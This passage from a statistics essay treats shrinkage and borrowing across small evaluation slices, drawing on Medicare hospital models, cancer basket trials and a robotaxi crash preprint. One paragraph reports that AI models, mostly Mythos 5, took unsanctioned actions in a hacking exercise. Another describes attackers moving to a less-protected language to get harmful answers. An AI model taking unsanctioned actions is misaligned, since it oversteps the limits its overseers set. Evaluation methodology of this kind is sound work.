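An evaluator cannot observe D, so they have to estimate how likely it is to be too large. That estimate depends heavily on whether they treat the slices as exchangeable. If the beta-binomial model with a mean of 1.72% and K = 246 is right, only about 5% of slices have true rates above 3.2%, and four failures in 100 cases raise the chance that Swahili general is one of them to about 15%. If the evaluator instead considers the other slices irrelevant to Swahili general and starts with every failure rate equally likely, the same four failures put that chance at about 77%. A hundred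 cases are too few to show which starting point is better, so whether blending looks safe depends largely on the evaluator's prior judgment.

Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2026), in *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects*, call the underlying problem the "tyranny of the majority". They distinguish aggregate loss, the average squared error over all units, from individual loss, the squared error for one unit. Individual loss is what matters for decisions such as dismissing a teacher or rewarding a hospital, but the usual shrinkage methods minimise aggregate loss.

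In their model, each unit's true effect comes from a distribution with its own variance, while the James–Stein method assumes one variance for all. The error from assuming a shared variance is the difference between the weights under the two assumptions, multiplied by the unit's observed distance from the mean, so it is largest for outliers. Suppose Swahili slices typically lie 2 points from the general mean rather than 0.72. K for those slices would then be 32, and Swahili general would get a weight of 0.76 instead of 0.29. Its blended rate would be 3.45%, rather than the 2.38% obtained with the variance that fits most slices.

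Giacomini and colleagues also find that assuming normal errors when the real ones are skewed can cause large bias for outliers. This is relevant to rare failures, whose counts are strongly skewed in small slices.

### Medicare's small hospitals

The best-documented dispute about exchangeability concerns American hospitals. Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, reported hospitals' death rates on a website called Hospital Compare, including the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days, adjusted for age, earlier illness and other risks.

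Many hospitals treat too few heart-attack patients to give a stable mortality rate. In 2006 the median hospital had 15 Medicare heart-attack patients, and a quarter had fewer than five. Medicare's model therefore treated hospitals' effects on mortality as draws from a single normal distribution and pulled each hospital's estimated rate towards the national average, most strongly for the smallest hospitals. A hospital with almost no patients got an almost exactly average estimate, regardless of how many of those patients died.

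Small hospitals tend to have higher death rates. Silber and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare mortality model and the volume-outcome relationship*, studied 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. They found that Medicare's model significantly underestimated deaths at low-volume hospitals, and that adding each hospital's number of patients to the model improved its predictions. The model pulled hospitals with less data more strongly towards the average, but having less data was also evidence that a hospital was worse than average.

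Medicare's administrators commissioned a review from a committee of statisticians. In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (2012), Ash, Fienberg and colleagues defended shrinkage itself. A hospital with two heart-attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, but its true rate is very unlikely to lie outside 5% to 25%, so publishing the observed rate would be a mistake. The committee made it a top priority to evaluate complements that depend on hospital characteristics, and thought there was a strong case for using the number of beds.

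On patient volume, though, the committee "neither endorses nor denies" its use in the complement. It raised three concerns:

- Some small hospitals perform well, and pulling them towards a poor average for small hospitals would be unfair.
- Low volume may be a result of poor quality as well as a cause, if patients avoid a hospital with a bad record.
- Small hospitals may appear worse because the model fails to capture how ill their patients are.

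The committee suggested that using volume from earlier years would probably avoid the problem of cause and effect. It also insisted on keeping hospital characteristics out of the benchmark for expected deaths. Otherwise Medicare would compare a poorly performing small hospital with others like it and might find nothing wrong.

George and colleagues, a group that included Silber, later tested the model on new patients. They fitted it to two years of data and made predictions for the following six months. The fifth of hospitals with the lowest volume had each treated at most 23 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years, too few to test the predictions for any single hospital, but together they had 1,302 patients in the test period. George and colleagues matched each of these to five patients of similar age, illness and predicted risk at the highest-volume hospitals.

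| Death rate within 30 days | Low-volume hospitals | Matched patients at high-volume hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted by Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with volume added | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Medicare's model predicted a gap of 1.5 points when the real gap was 8.5. Letting a hospital's expected effect vary with the logarithm of its volume brought the predicted gap to 7.7 points. Medicare's model could not capture this relationship because it assumed that a hospital's expected effect did not depend on its volume. George and colleagues also found that death rates were strongly associated with a hospital's number of beds, which patients' outcomes could not have affected.

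Matching removes only the differences that the records capture, so the 8.5 points may still include unrecorded differences in how ill the patients were. The committee's concerns about cause and fairness therefore still matter when judging a hospital's quality of care. They are weaker objections to using volume for prediction, because someone choosing where to go after a heart attack needs an accurate prediction even if nobody knows exactly why the risk is higher. The national average is also a single target, and although it would be more favorable to a good small hospital, it would make bad ones look safe.

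The link between volume and deaths extends beyond heart attacks, although its strength varies. In *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions*, Ross, Normand and colleagues (2010) found lower death rates at higher-volume hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. They also looked for volumes above which death rates stopped falling. *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients* combines 17 studies and finds odds of death about 10% lower at high-volume hospitals, but the results varied greatly between studies.

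The raw totals in that analysis show the opposite: across the 17 studies, 25.6% of patients at high-volume hospitals died, compared with 22.4% at low-volume ones. The combined result differs because it compares hospitals within each study before averaging, so a study with very ill patients and many large hospitals doesn't distort it. An evaluator who wants to know whether small slices fail more often should likewise compare slices on similar prompts.

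### Why slices of AI use are rarely exchangeable

A similar link between size and risk is plausible for AI systems. A language with little text online has few training examples and often few users, so it may have both a high failure rate and a small slice in the test set. The 75-prompt experiment and the study of Indic languages are fairly strong evidence that model behavior differs between languages. However, the disagreements in the Indic study do not show that models are least safe in the languages with the least training data, since a model could also refuse too much in a language it handles badly.

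Suppose a test covers 20 common slices with 1,000 cases each and a failure rate of 1%, and 50 rare slices with 40 cases each and a failure rate of 4%. On average, the rare slices would have 80 failures in their 2,000 cases. The Bühlmann–Straub formulas, applied to the average results, give a K of about 91 and a complement of 2.4%. The blended rate for the rare slices averages 2.9%, which corresponds to 57 failures. Blending preserves the total number of failures, so it assigns the other 23 to the common slices even though they happened in the rare ones.

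This is the hospital problem again, and collecting more slices of the same kind doesn't fix it. Another 50 rare slices would raise the complement, but the model would still pull rare and common slices towards a single mean. The error is clear across all fifty rare slices together, even though any one of them has too few cases to show it.

The number of graded cases is sometimes a poor guide to how rare a slice is. If an evaluator samples cases in proportion to real use, small slices are the ones people seldom use. If the evaluator grades 100 cases in every language, the sample sizes give no information about risk, but the languages are no more exchangeable than before. Any information about risk then comes from the amount of training data or use, and an evaluator who knows those figures should look at them directly. Medicare's question about cause and effect also applies here, because people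 may stop using a system that fails often in their language, which makes that slice small.

Evaluators also create slices because they expect trouble. A team might add a slice for questions about self-harm after receiving complaints, or one for a coding agent because it can take actions that a chatbot cannot. Such slices are not exchangeable with routine ones, and including them changes the estimates for all the others, making ordinary slices look worse. Leaving the coding agent out of the six-slice example, which raised K to 588 earlier, also lowers the complement from 1.72% to 1.35%. Swahili general's blended rate then drops from 2.38% to 1.73%, although its own record is unchanged. Omitting trouble spots makes every small slice look safer in this way.

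Attackers cause a different problem because they respond to the system's weaknesses. Suppose 1% of Swahili prompts come from attackers, who get a harmful answer half the time, and the system fails on 1% of the remaining prompts. The slice's failure rate is then 1.5%. If attackers learn that Swahili works better for them than English, their share of Swahili prompts might rise to 10%. The failure rate would then rise to 5.9% without any change to the system.

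If a slice's failure rate depends on where attackers go, it also depends on how well other slices are protected. Improving a filter in English could lower the failure rate in English but raise it in Swahili, as attackers move there. The complement for Swahili would then fall just as Swahili became more dangerous. Giving the direct estimate more weight would not be enough, because old Swahili cases would also be misleading.

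New versions of a system raise the same difficulty. Past versions are hard to treat as exchangeable slices because they have an order and developers release each one because they changed something. A version trained to refuse more requests should fail less often on harmful prompts, while one that can use new tools may fail in new ways. Fong and Holmes show that intervals for another case from a group already in the data can rely on exchangeability within that group, but that predictions for a new group need stronger assumptions. A version with no graded cases is a new group, so its estimate rests entirely on the assumption that it resembles earlier ones.

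Different models can behave very differently in the same test. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions. If every run had been equally likely to contain an unsanctioned action, a split at least this uneven towards Mythos 5 would happen about once in 3,000 exercises. The runs were not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies. Still, an average over all the models would be a doubtful complement for either Mythos 5 or its successor.

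Finally, slices can overlap. Swahili medical shares a language with Swahili general and a subject with English medical, so swapping its label with the coding agent's would change what an evaluator expects. Overlap can also cause double counting. If a report adds "all Swahili" as a seventh slice, with 4 failures in 140 cases, the formulas count those cases again, and the complement rises from 1.72% to about 1.83% though nobody has graded another case. The effect is small here, but a report that gives rates for every language, every subject and every combination counts each case three times.

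## Methods that limit borrowing between unlike slices

An evaluator who doubts that Swahili general belongs with the other five slices could report its direct estimate of 4.00% alone, but that estimate rests on only a hundred cases, and the other slices probably carry some information about this one. Several methods borrow from the other slices but borrow less when a slice looks different. Each loses some accuracy if the slices are in fact alike. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from clinical trials, where the slices are small groups of patients.

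### Capping the movement

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed the simplest method, limited translation, in the early 1970s. The evaluator computes the ordinary blend and limits how far it may move from the direct estimate:

movement = the smaller of (1 − Z) × |own rate − complement| and c × standard error.

The evaluator chooses c. The Swahili general slice has a standard error of 1.13 percentage points, using the pooled variance. Ordinary blending moves its estimate by 1.62 points, from 4.00% to 2.38%. With a cap of one standard error, the estimate moves only to 2.87%.

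The cap limits the bias from blending to c standard errors, however unusual the slice is. The table shows the root mean squared error for Swahili general, in percentage points, with the complement fixed at 1.72%.

| True rate | Direct estimate | Ordinary blend | Capped blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.72% | 1.30 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 4% | 1.96 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| 6% | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

If the slice is typical, the cap raises the error from 0.38 to 0.61, still less than half the error of the direct estimate. If the true rate is 6%, the cap prevents most of the harm from blending.

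The cap has no effect on Swahili medical, because blending moves its estimate by only 1.48 points, less than its standard error of 1.79 points. A tighter cap would make the estimate worse by holding it closer to the direct estimate of 0%. With a cap of half a standard error, the estimated failure rate would be 0.89%, the lowest of the six slices. A cap helps when a slice's own data show that it is unusual, but forty cases may not show this. If the true rate in Swahili medical were 6%, forty cases would still contain at most one failure about 30% of the time.

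### Heavy-tailed priors

The ordinary blend moves every slice of a given size the same fraction of the way to the complement. This is right if the true rates follow a normal distribution, where extreme rates are so improbable that a very high observed rate is mostly due to chance. Extreme rates are more likely under a heavy-tailed distribution, so blending moves a slice less once its observed rate is many standard errors from the complement.

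Suppose a slice of 1,000 cases has a failure rate of 6%. With the pooled variance, the ordinary blend is 5.2%. If the true rates instead follow a Student *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same variance *a*, the estimate rises to about 5.9%. But the same change slightly lowers the estimate for Swahili general, from 2.38% to 2.3%. Its observed rate is only two standard errors above the complement, and a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance also puts more slices close to the centre, so slightly more of the difference is attributed to chance.

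The horseshoe prior goes further by giving each slice its own variance. Slice k's distance from the common mean has variance τ²λₖ², where τ is shared by all slices and λₖ belongs to that slice alone. With sampling variance vₖ, the credibility weight is

Zₖ = τ²λₖ²/(τ²λₖ² + vₖ).

The prior for λₖ is a half-Cauchy distribution, which allows very large values. When τ² equals vₖ, the resulting weights cluster near 0 and 1, and their distribution is shaped like a horseshoe. Most slices' estimates move almost all the way to the mean, and a few hardly move.

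In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested this prior on drug effects in subgroups of patients. One of their simulations had 1,000 patients, 247 of whom had the event that the drug was meant to prevent or delay. Ten characteristics defined 25 overlapping subgroups. The drug worked overall but did nothing for one subgroup of 300 patients. They compared the horseshoe, fitted to all 25 subgroups together, with normal priors fitted to one characteristic at a time. The ranges in the table cover different settings of each prior. The errors are on the logarithmic scale of the hazard ratio, which compares event rates with and without the drug.

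| Method | Error in that subgroup | 95% intervals containing the truth | Subgroup correctly ranked worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.20 | 95% | 51% |
| Normal priors | 0.22–0.28 | 82–93% | 63–67% |
| Horseshoe | 0.28–0.31 | 73–81% | 65% |

Shrinkage made the estimate for this subgroup less accurate but made the subgroup easier to find, because without shrinkage one of the other 24 subgroups often looked worst by chance. An evaluator could use blended rates to choose which slice to examine next without trusting the blended rate for that slice.

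When the drug worked equally well for everyone, the horseshoe's error across all subgroups was 57% to 59% of the error without shrinkage, about as low as with complete pooling. Over all the simulations, the shrinkage methods reduced this overall error by 8% to 43%. But even 300 patients were often too few to keep a subgroup's estimate from being pulled toward the others.

Wolbers and colleagues also reanalysed GALLIUM, a lymphoma trial in which the drug reduced the rate of progression or death by about a third. In a low-risk subgroup with only 40 events, the direct estimate was a 17% increase. With so few events, the shrunken estimates depended heavily on the prior, ranging from an 11% reduction to a 32% reduction.

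### Mixture models

A mixture model puts a number on the evaluator's doubt. In 2016 Neuenschwander and others published a version for cancer trials, the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX. Each slice has a prior probability πₖ of belonging to the common pool. *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) sets out its two parts, which in this notation are

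ln(θₖ/(1 − θₖ)) ~ N(μ, σ²) with probability πₖ

ln(θₖ/(1 − θₖ)) ~ N(mₖ, wₖ) with probability 1 − πₖ.

In the first case, the slice shares μ and σ² with the others, and ordinary blending applies. In the second, it has its own prior mean and variance, which the other slices don't influence. Updating πₖ on the slice's results multiplies the odds that it belongs with the others by the probability of those results in the first case divided by their probability in the second.

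Beta distributions make the arithmetic easier. As before, the pool has a mean of 1.72% and a K of 246. Suppose a slice outside the pool has a prior mean of 5%, worth 20 cases of evidence. The probability of four failures in 100 cases is then 6.9% for a slice inside the pool and 8.2% for one outside it. The next table gives the results for three prior probabilities.

| Prior probability of belonging | Swahili general: after the data | Estimated rate | Swahili medical: after the data | Estimated rate |
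|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 2.59% | 0.94 | 1.49% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 3.35% | 0.62 | 1.55% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 4.01% | 0.15 | 1.64% |

A hundred cases hardly change the probability that Swahili general belongs to the group, so its estimate depends mainly on the evaluator's starting probability. For Swahili medical, even the starting probability matters little, because forty clean cases bring the outside estimate down to 1.67%. That figure gives the evaluator's 5% guess the weight of 20 cases. With a weight of 100 cases, the outside estimate would be 3.6%.

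A very vague outside prior can make it harder for a slice to leave the pool, even if the evaluator chose that prior to be open-minded about the slice. Suppose the prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Four failures in 100 then have a probability of only 1/101 outside the pool, because most of the prior is on rates far higher than 4%. The data now favour the pool by seven to one, and a prior probability of 0.5 that the slice belongs in the pool rises to 0.87.

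Best, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*, used a similar mixture for a single subgroup of patients. One part of the prior came from all the other patients' data, and the other was weak and centred on no effect. They recommend a tipping-point analysis, which finds the smallest prior weight on the other patients' data at which the drug counts as effective in the subgroup. In the six-slice example, the estimate for Swahili general falls below 3% only if the prior probability of belonging is at least 0.69, and readers can judge whether that value is reasonable.

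EXNEX has one pool, but a slice might belong with only some of the others. Multisource exchangeability models, which Hobbs and Landin applied to cancer trials in 2018, treat each pair of slices separately as either alike or unlike. Six slices form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns. The estimate is an average over these patterns, with more weight on those that fit the data better. In principle, the estimate for Swahili medical could then borrow from Swahili general and not from English, although its forty cases provide little evidence about which slices are like it.

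Slices can also be alike in only one respect. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* extends EXNEX to cover both a drug's benefits and its toxicity, and assigns a separate probability to each of the four combinations of borrowing or not borrowing on the two outcomes. A similar model could borrow between two languages on harmful answers but not on needless refusals.

### Error rates in basket trials

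A basket trial gives one drug to several small groups of patients, called baskets, whose cancers differ but share a genetic mutation. The shared mutation is a reason to expect similar responses across baskets, much as a shared model is a reason to expect similar behavior across slices of an AI system. The dangerous mistake is to see the drug work in most baskets and declare it effective in one where it does nothing. For an AI system, the equivalent is to declare an unsafe slice safe because the others are.

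Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, measured how often this happens. They based their simulations on a trial of the drug vemurafenib, with five baskets and a planned 13 patients in each. A response rate of 15% meant the drug was useless, and the target was 45%. They set each method's threshold so that the method would declare success in a given basket about 10% of the time if the drug was useless in every basket.

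An ordinary hierarchical model is a close relative of Bühlmann's blend. In trials where the drug worked in two, three or four of the five baskets, this model wrongly declared success in the others between 21.6% and 42.1% of the time. When the drug worked in four baskets, EXNEX wrongly declared success in the fifth 16.1% of the time. When the drug worked in all five, EXNEX detected the effect in 92.2% of baskets on average, compared with 88.0% for separate analyses.

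Daniells and colleagues usually set EXNEX's prior probability to 0.5, and found that the data did not change it enough. Their modified version uses the results to set it. The method excludes from borrowing any basket whose observed response rate differs from every other basket's by more than a cut-off. Each remaining basket's prior probability depends on how much its results overlap with those of the others. With a cut-off of zero, the error rate for the fifth basket fell from 16.1% to 11.2%, but average detection when all five responded fell to 89.8%.

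In a second set of simulations, each basket had a randomly chosen response rate, either between 0% and 15% or between 35% and 50%. The table gives the results in per cent and includes two further methods. Model averaging pools the baskets in different combinations and averages the results. The calibrated hierarchical model borrows strongly when a test finds the baskets similar and very little otherwise.

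| Method | False success per useless basket | Success detected | All five baskets correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analyses | 2.3 | 81.5 | 57.6 |
| Hierarchical model | 5.0 | 87.5 | 63.1 |
| Calibrated hierarchical model | 2.3 | 79.2 | 54.2 |
| Model averaging | 4.5 | 86.9 | 62.6 |
| EXNEX | 3.2 | 86.0 | 63.6 |
| Modified EXNEX, cut-off zero | 2.7 | 83.9 | 61.2 |

EXNEX kept most of the hierarchical model's gain in detection while adding about a third as many errors, which makes it the best compromise here. The calibrated model did worse than separate analyses because one unusual basket was enough to stop borrowing among all of them.

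The cut-off of zero suits these simulations because every basket has 13 patients, so two baskets often have exactly the same observed response rate. When Daniells and colleagues used the trial's actual basket sizes, from 7 to 20 patients, the modified method was little or no better at detecting success than separate analyses. No two of the six slices have the same direct estimate, so a cut-off of zero would prevent all borrowing between them.

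The ordinary hierarchical model did badly partly because five baskets are too few to estimate how much baskets differ. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) cites 2013 simulations by Freidlin and Korn on the errors this causes when only some cancers respond. With ten or fewer subgroups, the results contain too little information to show whether borrowing is appropriate. The six-slice example has the same weakness.

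### Clustering before blending

Another approach is to group similar slices and let each one borrow only from others in its group. If the evaluator groups them by observed failure rate, a slice with no failures goes into the safest group however little data it has.

van Rijn, Weber and Merz (2026), in *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating*, met this problem in group life insurance. They had death claims for 84 economic sectors from 2014 to 2022, and in half of the yearly records the insurer expected fewer than two deaths. Sorting the raw records put sectors without a death in the best risk group, and a single death could move a sector to the worst. So they blended each sector's record with the overall mean before sorting the blended values into five groups. They then combined the data within each group, blended again, and gave every sector the result for its group.

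This made prices steadier. With another year of data, a sector's price factor changed by 7.2% on average, compared with 14.5% or 16.6% for two versions that sorted the raw records. But van Rijn and colleagues did not test whether the factors predicted later deaths. Steadiness alone does not show that they would, because a method that gave every sector the same factor would be even steadier.

The same steps would be risky for Swahili medical. Dividing the six blended rates into two groups puts the coding agent and Swahili general in the first group and the remaining four slices in the second. The second group has 67 failures in 6,040 cases, or 1.1%, mostly from English. Swahili medical would drop from 1.48% to 1.1% before the second blend. It had so little data that the first blend moved it close to the average, and the sorting then grouped it with English as if the two were alike.

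Clustering also works poorly when the slices are all alike, because it then sorts them by chance differences. *Borrowing Strength with Nonexchangeable Priors over Subpopulations* (2012) proposes a model for trials in which disease subtypes are not exchangeable beforehand. The model treats the grouping as uncertain and assigns a probability to each way of dividing the subtypes. Grouping slices by language or subject before seeing the results also avoids the problem, because chance failures then cannot affect the groups.

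### Discounting old versions

Earlier versions of the same slice are tempting sources of data, but the system may have changed. Discounting keeps the old cases and counts each one as less than a full case. With Cⱼ failures in Eⱼ cases from the version j steps back, and j = 0 for the current one, the slice's own rate becomes

own rate = Σ λʲCⱼ / Σ λʲEⱼ,

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 all versions count equally, and near 0 only the current one counts. If the system never changed, discounting wastes data. With λ = 0.5 and equally large samples from every version, the result is never more precise than a plain average of three versions, however many there are.

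The right discount depends on the size of the slice. Let g be the variance of the change in a slice's true rate from one version to the next. An old record of n cases then estimates the current rate with variance s²/n + g, which makes it worth as much as

n/(1 + ng/s²)

new cases. Suppose rates typically change by half a percentage point, so that g is 0.000025. The 100 cases in Swahili general would be worth 84 new ones after one version change, or 0.84 each. The 4,000 cases in English general would be worth only 453, or 0.11 each. An old record can never be worth more than s²/g new cases, here about 510, because grading more old cases does not reveal how the system has changed since.

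Morris's study of 96 insurers of commercial vehicles found a similar pattern. The best-fitting λ, applied to past years, was 0.60 for small companies, 0.84 for medium ones and 0.13 for large ones. Estimating λ, the credibility weight Z and the complement together reduced prediction error by 25% compared with the Bühlmann–Straub model (90% interval 7% to 42%), though the gain comes from all three changes. When Morris added discounting as a separate step to a model that already gave small companies high weights, the error for those companies rose by 34%. An evaluator who discounts old cases should therefore recompute Z as well. With six slices, there is probably too little data to estimate λ.

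The right correction also depends on why old results differ from new ones. For trials that borrow patients from outside, *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where the outside patients have different known characteristics, from outcome drift, where patients with the same known characteristics still have different outcomes. An evaluator can correct covariate shift by reweighting old prompts to match current use, but reweighting does not correct outcome drift, which happens when the new version answers the same prompts differently.

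An evaluator who kept the old prompts can run them on the new version and grade the new answers, whereas a doctor cannot treat last year's patients again under this year's conditions. Rerunning even a sample gives a direct estimate of how much the failure rate has changed on those prompts, although it cannot detect a change in what users ask.

### When the slice is too thin to decide

Basket trials have small samples, but they are designed to detect large differences. Response rates of 15% and 45% are about 2.5 standard errors apart with 13 patients. Failure rates of 1.72% and 6% are only 1.4 standard errors apart with 40 cases, and reaching 2.5 would take about 125 cases. EXNEX may therefore have higher error rates on slices like Swahili medical than Daniells and colleagues found.

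Suppose the true failure rate in the Swahili medical slice is 6%. The most likely result in 40 cases is two failures, which in the mixture model above would lower the probability that the slice belongs to the pool only from 0.50 to 0.43. With 24 failures in 400 cases, that probability would fall to about 0.05, but the direct estimate would then have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, and the evaluator would have much less need to borrow.

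The other methods have the same problem, because they all use the slice's own results to detect that it is different. When those results are few, the evaluator has to decide from prior knowledge how much to borrow. *Design and analysis of umbrella trials* suggests using expert clinical opinion to set the amount of borrowing in trials with two subgroups, where estimating the variation between them may not be practical.

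Evaluators often have reason to expect an AI slice to be better or worse than average. For example, a system trained on little Swahili is more likely to do worse than average on Swahili slices than better. A cap or a horseshoe prior treats both directions alike. Evaluators can include this knowledge in EXNEX through the slice's own prior mean, as with the 5% in the earlier example, or in a regression complement through a covariate. As with any complement, they should set the assumed rate before grading, because forty cases will do little to correct a bad guess.

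## A worked case: robotaxi crashes by city and software version

An insurer of robotaxis needs a crash rate for every city where the cars drive, and the cars change with each software update. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) uses cities and software versions as the slices, and the failures are 648 crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The paper is a single-author preprint from June 2026. It reports enough numbers for readers to check many of its results by hand, and several fail that check.

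The crash data come from reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They cover June 2025 to April 2026 and count every reported crash regardless of fault, including those where another driver hits a taxi at a red light. Jang notes that liability claims against Waymo are far rarer, at about 0.43 per million miles.

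Since 16 June 2025, NHTSA has required companies to report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, a single vehicle was involved, or the company's own car struck something (Waymo 2025, release notes). Waymo concluded that it could no longer compare its rate for all crashes with that of human drivers. Comparing cities still makes sense if they have a similar mix of crash types.

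The reports don't include mileage, so Jang used Waymo's published totals to estimate about 116 million miles for the whole period. Jang then divided these miles between the cities according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. The table gives the resulting rates per million miles, blended with the overall rate of 5.59.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate | Z | Blended rate |
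|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.37 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.62 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.72 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.29 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Blending lowers Austin's rate by 40%, to 6.12 crashes per million miles. But Austin's 74 crashes in 7.29 million miles give an exact 95% interval of about 8.0 to 12.7, well above the blended rate. If the true rate were 6.12, we would expect 45 crashes, and the probability of 74 or more would be about 1 in 30,000.

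### Why Austin gets so little weight

The preprint doesn't report the credibility coefficient K, but we can calculate it from the weights. Since Z = n/(n + K), K equals n(1 − Z)/Z. For Austin that is 7.29 × 0.885/0.115, or 56 million miles, and the other three cities give the same figure. A city would therefore need 56 million miles to get a weight of one half, which at the average rate means more than 300 crashes.

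A simpler estimate of the within-city variance leads to a very different K. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, s² equals the mean rate, 5.59. The Bühlmann–Straub formula then gives a between-city variance *a* of 7.76, and K is 5.59/7.76, or about 0.7 million miles. Austin's weight becomes 0.91, and its blended rate becomes 9.7.

Jang's hierarchical model supports the higher weight. In its simplest form, a city with N crashes gets a weight of N/(N + 1/τ²), where τ is the typical difference between cities on a logarithmic scale. The fitted τ is 0.38, so 1/τ² is about 7 crashes and Austin's weight is 74/81, again 0.91.

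The weights in the table are low because Jang estimated s² from the scatter between small cells of data rather than assuming a Poisson distribution. Each cell covers one software version in one city in one quarter. If Jang estimated *a* with the usual formula, a K of 56 million miles requires an s² of about 144, 26 times the Poisson value.

Using the scatter between cells is reasonable in principle. An evaluator would use the same batch method for correlated cases, and it captures real changes in the crash rate that a Poisson model leaves out. But it requires correct mileage for every cell, and the preprint gives no miles by version. One version label also accounts for about 99% of the crashes.

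Splitting the mileage wrongly between software versions could greatly inflate s². Suppose the taxis drive 10 million miles in a city in one quarter and have 56 crashes, 55 with the main software version and one with another. If the analyst divides the miles evenly between the versions, the rates are 11.0 and 0.2 crashes per million miles, and these two cells alone give an s² of 292. Almost all of that comes from the assumed mileage split. Quarters cause a similar problem because the period runs from June to April, which leaves the first and last of its five quarters incomplete.

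Real variation could justify a K somewhat above 0.7 million miles, but hardly one of 56 million. In a quarter with 40 expected crashes, a Poisson count typically differs from 40 by about 6. With 26 times the variance, it would typically differ by about 32, so some quarters would have almost no crashes and others more than 70.

### Checking the mileage

Austin's high rate is itself doubtful. Waymo regularly publishes cumulative miles by city, so we can find the miles for a given period by subtraction. The next table subtracts the totals through June 2025, as EVMagz reported them, from Waymo's totals through March 2026.

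| City | Jang's estimate, June–April (millions) | Published miles, July–March (millions) | Crashes per million published miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 37.2 | 6.8 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 34.2 | 3.9 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 35.4 | 5.3 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 12.6 | 5.9 |

The last column divides each city's full crash count by only nine months of miles, so the true rates are somewhat lower. Even so, Austin's rate is close to the four-city average (5.4) and lower than San Francisco's.

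This doesn't depend on the June figures. Waymo put Austin at 6.3 million miles in an update that gave a four-city total of 127 million. Shahan (2025), in *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, dates these figures to September 2025. Waymo therefore drove about 9.5 million miles in Austin between October and March alone, more than Jang's estimate for the whole period.

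The error comes from using each city's share of lifetime miles when the service was growing at different speeds in different cities. According to Waymo, Austin had 10.7 million of the 170.7 million miles driven through December 2025, or 6.3%. But most of Austin's driving was recent, and its share of the miles from July to March was 10.5%. Phoenix had a long history, so its lifetime share of 40% was too high for this period. Jang tested totals from 100 to 130 million miles, but changing the total scales every city's rate by the same factor, so the test could not detect an error in how the miles were divided between cities.

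Through June 2026, Waymo counted 0.52 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in Austin, the lowest rate of its five listed cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and the study counted crashes serious enough to report to the police.

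The blended rate of 6.12 is close to the corrected figure for Austin, but the weight used to produce it is hard to defend. Heavy shrinkage happened to offset an uncorrected mileage error. With the published miles and a Poisson variance, K is about 3.4 million miles, Austin's own record gets a weight of 0.79, and its blended rate is 5.8. If Austin had been twice as dangerous as the other cities, Jang's weights would have removed most of the difference from the estimate.

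Evaluators who grade a fixed set of cases know how many are in each slice. Those who count incidents in real use have the same problem as Jang, and need usage figures for each language or version over exactly the same period as the incidents.

### Borrowing from similar cities

Jang doesn't rely on the simple blend for new cities, because a city's roads and traffic are known beforehand and the cities are therefore not exchangeable. The main model describes the crash rate λ for city c and software version v as

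ln λ = general level + effects of known characteristics + city effect + version effect + city–version effect.

The known characteristics are the share of main roads, intersection density, the share of intersections with signals, and the amounts of driving in rain, in fog and at night. The city effect covers differences they don't explain. In the exchangeable version of the model, city effects are independent, so a high rate in San Francisco is no more informative about Boston than about any other city. In Jang's alternative, city effects are correlated, more strongly between similar cities.

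A neural network learns the resemblance from data about human driving. Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 hexagons about 460 metres across and described each by its roads, population, land use and past crashes. The network turns each description into a list of 32 numbers. In training, it learns to give similar lists to hexagons where human drivers crash at similar rates. Averaging the lists over a city gives the city's position φ, and the similarity between cities c and d is

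S = exp(−‖φ(c) − φ(d)‖²/2ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. S is 1 for identical positions and approaches 0 for distant ones. Jang set ℓ so that the median pair of cities has a similarity of 0.5.

The covariance between two city effects is σ²S, where σ² is the variance of a single city effect. If only one city had data, a new city's expected effect would be S times that city's effect, and the remaining variance would be σ²(1 − S²). Boston's similarity to San Francisco is 0.87, so if only San Francisco had data, Boston's expected effect would be 87% of San Francisco's, and its remaining standard deviation would be about half of what it is in the exchangeable model. When several cities have data, the model calculates a weight for each that accounts for their similarities to one another.

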